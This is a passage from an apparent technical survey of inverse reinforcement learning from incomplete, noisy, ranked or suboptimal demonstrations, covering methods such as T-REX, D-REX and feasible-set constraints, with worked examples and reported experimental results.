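The patrol and taxi methods assume that whatever the observer does see is correct. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, drop that assumption. They add an observation model, which gives the probability that the camera reports one thing when the person's real state and action are another. Their method looks for the reward R that maximises

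P(R) × Π Σ P(steps | R) P(observations | steps).

The sum runs over all sequences of real steps that could have produced a recording, and the product runs over the recordings. The algorithm therefore handles hidden and misread steps in the same way, and it adjusts the reward directly instead of alternating between two stages.

Suresh and Doshi tested their method on a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person put blemished ones in a bin and good ones back on a conveyor belt. The robot had twelve recordings, and people walking past the camera hid an average of about four states in each. Suresh and Doshi estimated that the vision software was wrong about 30% of the time. For comparison, they gave the expectation-maximisation method the same observation model. The robot then sorted 50 fake onions with each learned policy.

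| Method | Blemished onions binned | Good onions binned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing over hidden steps | 23 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 0.92 | 0.767 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 16 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned. The first policy threw away far fewer good onions. The gap in recall is small and might disappear with another 50 onions. The robot's vision can also fail while it sorts, so some mistakes in the table may not come from the learned reward.

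Suresh and Doshi's method requires the camera's error rates in advance. Bogert and Doshi's method instead estimates the observation model during learning and allows for stray observations caused by other objects. In a small gridworld, the errors of an algorithm that attributed every observation to the demonstrator grew rapidly as the number of distracting objects increased. An algorithm that had rough information about the source of each observation did nearly as well with 13 distractors as one that had the true path.

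A learner that only has to copy the demonstrator may not need complete trajectories. *SparseDice* (Camacho, Gur and colleagues, 2021) addresses demonstrations that contain only some of a trajectory's state-action pairs, such as incomplete user logs. It builds on ValueDice, an imitation method that matches how often the expert takes each action in each state. *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022) reports that ValueDice fails on trajectories with missing steps. Camacho and colleagues attribute its trouble with such data to overfitting, and add penalties to the training objective to reduce it. On simulated robot control tasks, the resulting policies were often comparable to those learned from full trajectories. But the method learns a policy, not a reward, so these results don't show that sparse data are enough to infer what the expert wants.

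### Places the demonstrator never went

A missing step still happened, and the steps around it contain clues about it, but there are no comparable clues for a state that no one has visited. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study what an observer can conclude from a fixed set of recordings that leaves out part of the environment. Their expert acts optimally and never at random. The observer also has recordings of someone who may try other actions, and the recordings are the only evidence of where each action leads.

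Earlier work defined the feasible reward set by requiring the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require only that it earn the highest return from the expert's starting state, so the observer doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states she never reaches. But the observer still needs to know what return her alternatives would have earned, which can depend on a state that appears in no demonstration.

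Suppose the left wall of room 1 in the corridor has a door, and the walker still goes right at every step. Other visitors have gone left in rooms 2 to 5, but nobody has tried the door.

| What she wants | Is walking right optimal if the door leads to room 5? | Is it optimal if the door leads back into room 1? |
|---|---|---|
| The last room | No | Yes |
| Not to go left | Yes | Yes |
| Room 3 | No | No |

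If she wanted room 3, she would turn back after passing it, wherever the door leads, so the observer can rule that reward out. A dislike of going left explains her walk in every case. Whether "wants the last room" explains it depends on where the door leads. Lazzati and colleagues call the rewards that fit under every possibility the sub-feasible set, and those that fit under at least one the super-feasible set. The true feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no one can learn tighter bounds from the recordings. Even unlimited recordings of the same people would not narrow these bounds, so someone would have to open the door to find out where it leads.

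Only the larger set is certain to contain her true reward, so the smaller one isn't necessarily safer to act on. For example, if she wants the last room and the door leads back into room 1, her true reward is in the larger set but not in the smaller one. The smaller set always contains a reward of 0 for whatever she did and −1 for anything else, and a learner that maximises this reward simply copies her.

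Without the other visitors, nobody would know what going left does in any room. It might lead straight to room 5 from every room. Walking right would then be the best way to see room 3, and "wants room 3" would be back in the larger set. Lazzati and colleagues also present a negative result for the case where the only data come from an expert who never varies her actions.

With limited recordings, even the two bounds are estimates. The PIRLO algorithm allows a margin of error around the estimated transition probabilities, so that with high probability its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them. It needs more data than an algorithm without the margins. Most of the extra precision has to come from the wider recordings. The expert's own recordings only need to show each state she visits once, because she always takes the same action there.

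### Information that only the demonstrator had

A demonstration can also be recorded in full and still lack information the demonstrator had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. The quarter of patients with low blood pressure do best on treatment A, and the rest do best on treatment B. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. To an observer, the doctors seem to give similar patients B three times out of four and A otherwise.

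Noisy rationality with β = 1 would explain this as B having a reward 1.10 higher than A for every patient, with a quarter of the decisions being mistakes. A system that acted on that reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. The data fit the doctors' real rule equally well, so an observer's choice between the two explanations depends on whether she trusts the records or the doctors more.

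Benac and colleagues put their faith in the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to be optimal. Their method allows a separate correction zₙ to the reward for each trajectory n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, and looks for the smallest corrections that make the actions fit:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖ while keeping the mismatch between recorded and optimal actions below a chosen limit.

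If all corrections are zero, this is ordinary IRL. In the blood pressure example, the patients on B need no correction, and each patient on A needs one large enough to make A the better choice.

The size of a correction can measure missing information only if its effect on the reward has a fixed scale. Otherwise the algorithm could halve every correction and double its effect, which would halve the measured amount of missing information without changing the reward. The method therefore adds the corrections directly to the reward as a limited number of bumps. Each bump raises or lowers an action's reward around one point in the space of recorded states, and the size of the correction is the sum of the bumps' absolute heights. The algorithm first learns a shared reward by ordinary IRL. It then freezes that reward and fits the corrections with a penalty on their size, so that they account only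 for what the shared reward can't.

In simulated navigation tasks, where the amount of hidden information was known, corrections were larger when more information was hidden, as expected. The average correction was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one such fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when there were two separate hidden facts.

Benac and colleagues then tested the algorithm on two medical tasks. One was a simulator of brain tumour treatment with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The other used real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians chose each hour between no treatment, a drug to raise the pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. They hid some of the recorded variables from the algorithm in both tasks.

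| Task and available information | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with corrections | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but the least useful variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
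| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In both tasks, the corrections grew as useful information disappeared. Adding weakly predictive variables to the intensive-care data barely changed them, which suggests that the measure responds to relevant information rather than the number of variables. When time was the only variable available in the cancer simulator, the largest corrections came around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL had failed to predict the treatment. An analyst could use this pattern to decide what to record next time.

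The higher match rates are weaker evidence because the algorithm fits each correction to the same actions it then has to match. Benac and colleagues point out that a large enough correction could encode a whole sequence of actions. The sizes of the corrections are more informative, but only for comparing versions of the same dataset.

Even with every recorded variable available, the intensive-care data needed an average correction of 5.63. Some of that may reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside but didn't record. But tired doctors' mistakes and differences of opinion between doctors would also require corrections, and the method can't tell these causes apart. Because it assumes near-optimal decisions, it calculates how much missing information would be needed to explain every decision as near-optimal, rather than estimating how much is actually missing.

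## Ranked poor demonstrations and policies that outperform them

Most of the methods so far look for a reward under which the demonstrator did well, apart from some mistakes. This doesn't work if she did badly throughout. Suppose the corridor walker wants to reach the last room but is so unsteady that she only gets to room 3 on her best walk, gets to room 2 on another, and stays in room 1 on her worst. A learner that matches her average feature counts spends as much time in each room as she did, so it earns the same return. Optimising a fitted reward may not help either, because a reward that makes these walks look good treats rooms 1 to 3 as the places she wanted to be.

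If she also ranks her walks, the learner can tell that rooms further to the right are better, and it can try room 5. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. It needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best, but no scores and no record of the demonstrator's actions. A ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which would score every walk the same.

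Going beyond the best demonstration still involves guessing that the trend in the rankings continues. For example, someone who prefers a cake with 100 grams of sugar to one with 50, and one with 150 to either, may not want one with 500.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

T-REX trains a neural network to give each state s a reward r(s), so that better trajectories have higher totals. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the network's probability for that ordering is

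P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp(Σⱼ r(s)) / [exp(Σᵢ r(s)) + exp(Σⱼ r(s))],

where Σᵢ and Σⱼ add up the rewards of the states in each trajectory. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which applies the exponential formula of noisy rationality to a choice between two trajectories. The loss for the pair is −log P, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small.

Suppose the network currently gives room 1 a reward of 0.1, room 2 a reward of 0.3 and room 3 a reward of 0.8. A clip from a worse walk shows rooms 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 0.5. A clip from a better walk shows rooms 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 1.4. The probability of the correct ordering is e^1.4 / (e^0.5 + e^1.4) = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34, compared with 1.24 if the ranking were reversed. Training reduces the loss by raising the reward of room 3, which appears only in the better clip, and lowering that of room 1, which appears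 only in the worse one. It also raises the reward of room 2, which appears twice in the better clip and once in the worse one.

Rooms 4 and 5 are in neither clip, so their rewards depend on how the network generalises. A network that takes the room number as input may well continue the upward trend. A table with a separate entry for each room would leave both entries at their starting values, giving the learner no incentive to go there.

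Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short clips from the demonstrations and labels each pair of clips by the ranking of the demonstrations they came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a low-ranked demonstration can include short stretches of good play. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues started the clip from the better demonstration no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good demonstration with the late stages of a bad one, and it favours rewards that increase as the game progresses.

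Learning the reward this way is a classification problem and requires no planning. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy in the environment to maximise the learned reward.

### Robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement learning agents and ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, three robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. T-REX received only the worst demonstrations. The results below are distances travelled.

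| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

With T-REX, Hopper came close to the best achievable distance, even though the demonstrations covered less than a quarter of it. On the four-legged Ant, better demonstrations made little difference to T-REX, which ended up far behind the best demonstration. The learned reward for Ant correlated less well with the true reward. The agents also received a standard penalty for straining their joints, but this penalty alone did not make them move forward.

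For eight Atari games, the network received screen images with the score and the number of lives masked. Brown and colleagues also tested imperfect rankings by showing pairs of games to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They collected six judgements for each pair and used the most common one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
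|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' labels. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because they use the best of three training runs, and identifying that run requires knowing the true score.

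A high score also doesn't show that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the true scores of new games poorly, but the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. When Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best human in three games but failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which also involve mazes. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that comparisons are less informative in long games because their sections are hard to compare.

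In Hopper, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were ranked in the wrong order. It also worked on most of the robot tasks without a supplied ranking, if the demonstrations came from an agent that was still learning and later attempts were assumed to be better. These demonstrations are a useful source of evidence because Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method excludes demonstrators who are still learning.

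The loss is still in use, although the 2019 scores are dated. *TROFI* (2025), for example, uses it to add rewards to a fixed dataset that has none, so that an agent can learn from the data.

### Failures and artificial rankings

In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson learned from demonstrations that were labelled as successes or failures instead of ranked. As Brown and colleagues describe it, their version of maximum entropy IRL finds a policy that matches the average feature counts of the successes while avoiding those of the failures. It requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The labels help rule out shared behaviour as the reason for success. For example, if a waiter walks quickly both when he delivers the soup and when he spills it, walking quickly can't be what makes a delivery good.

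Recent work still uses labelled failures. *TaRL* (2026) learned rewards for robots with a sense of touch from 200 successful and 800 failed demonstrations per task. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models for robots need more such data. It found that existing models give too much weight to signs of progress and too little to behaviour people would consider unacceptable.

Labels and rankings both take human effort. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which generates the ranking automatically. D-REX first clones the demonstrator's behaviour. It then runs the clone many times, replacing varying proportions of its actions with random ones, for example 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. D-REX assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse, ranks the runs accordingly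 and passes them to T-REX. If a feature becomes rarer as the noise increases, the learned reward will tend to favour it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Beam Rider it scored 7,220 against the demonstration's 2,216, and in Enduro 248 against 134. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards did more than reward survival by training other agents with a reward of 1 for every moment the game continued. These agents also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so high scores in those games are weak evidence that D-REX inferred the player's aims. The survival-trained agents scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, where D-REX did well.

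D-REX also needed some human help. Without extra examples of doing nothing that were ranked last, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive.

The assumption that more noise means worse performance can fail too. If the corridor walker's clone always goes left in room 1, it walks into the wall forever, and random steps can only improve its chances of reaching room 5. In the Atari experiments, clones without noise often got stuck in a similar way, for instance by failing to release a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level was set at 2%. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. According to *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), noise is effective only if it happens to occur in the states that matter.

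Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much worse each run is. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that, given runs with noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, D-REX would place the middle run's reward halfway between the other two, just as it would for 0%, 50% and 100%. Its method instead measures how performance changes with noise and fits the reward to that curve.

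### When the learner is certain to do better

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned policy must outperform the demonstrations:

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

J(π*) is the best achievable return under the true reward and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, so the left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best return. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the discounted feature counts of the learned and optimal policies, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state.

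In the corridor, γ = 0.9 and the best return is 7.29. Suppose ε_Φ is zero and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.1. The right side is then 2, so the guarantee covers any demonstrator who earns less than 5.29. If γ is 0.99, the same error makes the right side 20, because errors add up over a longer future.

The proof assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, and that the true reward equals this sum plus a bounded error. Any bounded reward fits this description if the error can be large, but the guarantee is useful only if the error is small, which means the true reward must be nearly linear in the learner's features. The features can be complicated, such as the internal activations of a neural network, but the approximation has to hold in every state, including those that no demonstration reached. Nobody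 can check this without knowing the true reward. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but her demonstrations may make the reward harder to learn.

Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, derive a similar condition that doesn't require a linear reward. They assume instead that the demonstrator misjudges the rewards at random each time she chooses, in a way that amounts to noisy rationality. Such conditions don't imply that ranking always works, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* constructs a case in which T-REX and D-REX both keep a constant error.

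Rankings narrow down the possible rewards. Brown and colleagues calculate that if each comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them. The calculation assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from all possible ones, which they acknowledge is infeasible. Real comparisons come from a limited range of behaviour and may repeatedly fail to eliminate the same wrong rewards.

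### Accurate rankings and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how serious this can be. They simulated an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they added noise to expert policies to produce 324 trajectories and labelled all 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They then trained a reward network on these comparisons and a policy on the learned reward.

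| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new trajectories almost perfectly, but policies trained on them behaved much worse than policies trained on the true rewards. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task, for example), so poor optimisation did not cause the bad behaviour.

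In the feeding task, nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. This learned reward agrees with the true reward until the spoon reaches the mouth, but a policy that maximises it moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, because fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data.

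This is causal confusion, in which a learned reward relies on something that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. Testing the reward on more trajectories of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, which appears when a policy is optimised against the reward and reaches states where the correlation no longer holds.

Tien and colleagues examined several possible causes:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter.
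- **Network size.** Larger networks did not reliably help. One of them matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the states that the trained policy visited.
- **Wrong labels.** A simulated user who chose by the exponential formula mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse.
- **Hidden information.** In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had all the relevant information, and 4% when it couldn't observe the food. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.
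- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires contact at a new point each time, without too much force. The network had all the measurements needed to work this out but failed to do so. Performance improved drastically when it received an extra input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

The result on wrong labels seems to conflict with T-REX's tolerance of 15% errors in Hopper, but differences between the tasks may explain this. Hopper mostly has to move forward. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from at least 7,140 comparisons were roughly right for HalfCheetah, another running task, which they attribute to its simple true reward, based almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's successes with running robots are therefore limited evidence about tasks with more complicated goals.

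Two obvious remedies did not work. Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the training data, but the policy exploited errors in the penalty too and performed even worse. They also collected new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, and the policies remained poor.

Another option is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attaches an explanation to each comparison and trains the reward to depend on what the explanation mentions. It reports much less causal confusion than with comparisons alone, and the learned rewards transferred to new tasks that shared those reasons.

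The same problem affects reward models for language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. When all the training examples had the same majority category, such as fruit, the model seemed to learn "not fruit" and often did no better than chance on other categories. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the content of a response from irrelevant properties such as its length.

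*CriticHack* (2026) recommends testing robot reward models on plausible failures, such as performing the right action on the wrong object, and monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the learned reward. Both checks require someone who already knows what a good outcome looks like.

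## Several imperfect demonstrators who each know part of the task

Ranking methods such as T-REX need some demonstrators to be better than others. Suppose one baker kneads well but burns the crust, and another bakes well but barely kneads. Their bread may be equally poor, which leaves nothing to rank, even though together they show how to do both jobs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, replaces the ranking with a limit on each person's errors. Someone specifies that a demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most an amount ε, and the learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within that limit.

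### Combining the constraints

The method describes behaviour by its occupancy d(s, a), the discounted share of time that a demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. These shares add up to one. Multiplying each share by its reward and summing gives r·d, which is the demonstrator's return times 1 − γ. Her loss under reward r is her regret on the same scale:

L(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum is over the occupancies d′ of all possible policies. Kim and colleagues require L(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k. Their rewards are non-negative and sum to one, so a loss always lies between 0 and 1.

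Each declaration amounts to a linear constraint. Let v assign a value to every state, with v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action a. No policy can then earn more than v(s) from state s. A reward r passes all the tests if some such v satisfies

(1 − γ)v₀ − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k,

where v₀ is the average of v over the starting states. The unknowns r and v appear only in sums with fixed coefficients, so ordinary linear programming can search for rewards that pass.

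For example, suppose a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry all lead to work, and the true reward is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the others. Anna splits her trips evenly between the bridge and the tunnel, and Ben splits his evenly between the bridge and the ferry. Each loses 0.5 on average, compared with always taking the bridge, so an accurate declaration is ε = 0.5.

| Reward for bridge, tunnel, ferry | Anna's loss | Ben's loss | Passes at ε = 0.5? | Passes at ε = 0.4? |
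|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 0, ½, ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

At ε = 0.5, Anna's constraint excludes exactly the rewards that give the ferry more than ⅔, and Ben's does the same for the tunnel. Each demonstrator therefore supplies evidence about the route that only the other takes.

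Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when her loss under some remaining reward is greater than her ε. This must happen if she spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator used. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used ten pairs between them. A reward of 0.1 for each of those pairs and 0 for all others makes every earlier demonstrator optimal, so it is still in the set. If the new demonstrator spends 30% of her time on other pairs, she loses 0.03 under that reward, and any ε below 0.03 excludes it.

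### What the constraints can recover

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the largest loss that the truly optimal behaviour d* would have under any reward still in the set. If this gap is zero, d* is optimal under every reward in the set. They prove two upper bounds on the gap, both assuming that every ε is large enough to keep the rewards the learner is looking for in the set.

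One bound depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour:

gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε).

The minimum is taken over the demonstrators and all their mixtures, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancies. A commuter who takes the bridge 99% of the time and the tunnel otherwise has a distance of 0.02 from d* and an ε of 0.01, so the gap is at most 0.03. For Anna and Ben the bound is 1.5, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

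The other bound doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal, but every seriously wrong reward has to conflict with somebody's declaration. Suppose that under a wrong reward r̃, optimal behaviour falls short of the best by more than δ. Suppose also that some demonstrator k falls short of optimal behaviour, under the same wrong reward, by more than εₖ − δ. Then

L(r̃, dₖ) = L(r̃, d*) + r̃·(d* − dₖ) > δ + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ,

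so her constraint excludes r̃. If there is such a demonstrator for every reward this wrong, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

The constraints limit how strong a mistaken preference can be, but they don't rule out any mistaken preference entirely. Suppose every ε is 0.1 and we mix one part of any reward, however wrong, with nine parts of a flat reward, which is equal for every state and action. The flat part gives all policies the same return, so every loss shrinks to a tenth of its size and can't exceed 0.1. The mixture therefore satisfies every constraint, no matter how many demonstrators there are, and it has the same optimal policies as the wrong reward.

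Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, avoid this problem by assuming that one expert is optimal. Her ε is zero, which leaves no room for diluted wrong rewards that would make her behaviour suboptimal. The other experts then limit how much worse the actions she avoids can be. In one of their examples, the optimal expert chooses action A₁, a weaker expert chooses A₂, and they behave identically afterwards. The reward must then satisfy

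0 ≤ r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ε.

The corridor example had no limit of this kind, because walking right was consistent with any dislike of going left, however strong. Suppose a second walker has the same dislike, c per step, but always goes left. With γ = 0.9, she loses 10c. If the observer knows that she loses at most 5, then c is at most 0.5, and the loss from wrongly sending someone through the door is also at most 0.5.

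An extra expert adds no information about the reward if she acts exactly like the optimal expert, or if ε, the bound on her suboptimality, is so large that any behaviour would satisfy it. Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the feasible set of rewards from samples is harder with several experts than with one.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner needs a single reward to plan with, and the flat reward is always in Kim and colleagues' set. They therefore choose the reward that maximises

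r·(d̄ − d_base),

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy and d_base is that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. In the commuting example, a baseline that picks routes at random takes each one a third of the time. The bridge is the only route that Anna and Ben, on average, take more often than that. At ε = 0.5 this rule gives the bridge the whole reward, which is correct.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider how to choose when several rewards fit the demonstrations and no baseline or other information is available. Many algorithms return any reward that fits, which works only if it happens to be close to the true one. A cautious learner could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, but this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They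 prefer to minimise the average loss over the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that fit.

An average depends on how the learner weights the rewards, and even a uniform prior can make some actions more likely than others before the learner sees any demonstrations. Suppose a person at a fork can go left, which ends her trip, or right, which leads to a second fork with two more options. If the reward for each of the four steps is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, going right is optimal under 62% of reward functions, because she can then pick the better of the two later steps.

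Lazzati and Metelli's prior makes every deterministic policy equally likely. They derive a formula for the average reward, or centroid, under three behavioural models: optimal behaviour, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. Planning with the centroid minimises the average loss, for the same reason that Ramachandran and Amir's learner could plan with the posterior mean. The prior still depends on how the observer describes the environment. If the observer listed the right turn as two separate actions, more policies would turn right, and the prior would again make that turn more likely.

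Commuters make only one choice between three routes, so a uniform prior treats the routes equally. Averaging all the rewards that satisfy Anna's and Ben's constraints gives about 0.40 for the bridge and 0.30 for each of the other two routes. This average, the centroid, leads to the same decision as the baseline rule, but with a much weaker preference.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move a walker from one square to another. Walkers start on random squares. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there. In one version, each demonstrator knows a different single portal. In the other, the first demonstrator knows one portal and each later demonstrator learns one more, so the twentieth knows them all. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps,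 and the results are averages over 20 random maps. The error is the loss that truly optimal behaviour incurs under the learned reward.

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Accumulating | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Accumulating | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

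When each of the 20 demonstrators knows a different portal, 19 of them ignore any given portal. Maximum entropy IRL fits a single reward to the pooled data, so adding more demonstrators barely helps it. The feasible-set method improves almost as much as it does when knowledge accumulates, even though no demonstrator is close to optimal.

Kim and colleagues also prove that bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. In their example, one person nearly always picks the better of two actions and a crowd always picks the worse one. If the crowd is large enough, maximum entropy IRL learns a reward that favors the worse action. The crowd doesn't affect the feasible-set method, because everyone in it has an ε of 1, which excludes no reward functions. This works only because someone has already identified the good demonstrator.

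The grid experiment did not use such knowledge. Every demonstrator had an ε of 0.1, however many portals she knew, and the maximum entropy method assumed the same reliability for everyone. Another limitation is that the error measure would give a flat reward a perfect score of zero, since every policy is optimal under it. The selection rule tends to avoid flat rewards, but the results don't show how much true reward a policy trained on the learned reward would earn.

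A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with five arithmetic tools (add, subtract, multiply, divide and power). Each problem required a chain of one to five tool calls. Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 problems, the model had to score the correct solution higher than a copy with one wrong tool name. Its accuracy averaged 70.2%, and rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

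The test was small, with 200 synthetic validation problems and ten training runs. The feasible-set method also used a baseline that wrote "unknown" for every tool, while maximum entropy IRL used only the demonstrations. Comparing the demonstrators with that baseline directly favours correct calls over "unknown", so part of the difference may come from the baseline and not from combining constraints. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned scores. Tien and colleagues found with robots that accurate comparisons don't guarantee good behaviour, so a win rate of 75% is weak evidence about what such a policy would do.

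### Where the limits come from

The method depends on someone supplying a suitable ε for each demonstrator. In the commuting example, ε = 0.4 excludes the true reward, but the learner still takes the bridge because the selection rule gives that route 0.87 and the others 0.07 each.

Trusting the wrong person does more damage. Suppose Clara always takes the ferry, and someone wrongly declares her optimal by setting her ε to 0. Every remaining reward must then make the ferry at least as good as the other routes. With Anna and Ben still at 0.5, the selection rule gives the ferry ⅔ and the bridge ⅓, so one false declaration overrides the evidence from two accurate ones. The error goes undetected because the flat reward satisfies any set of limits, so the feasible set never becomes empty.

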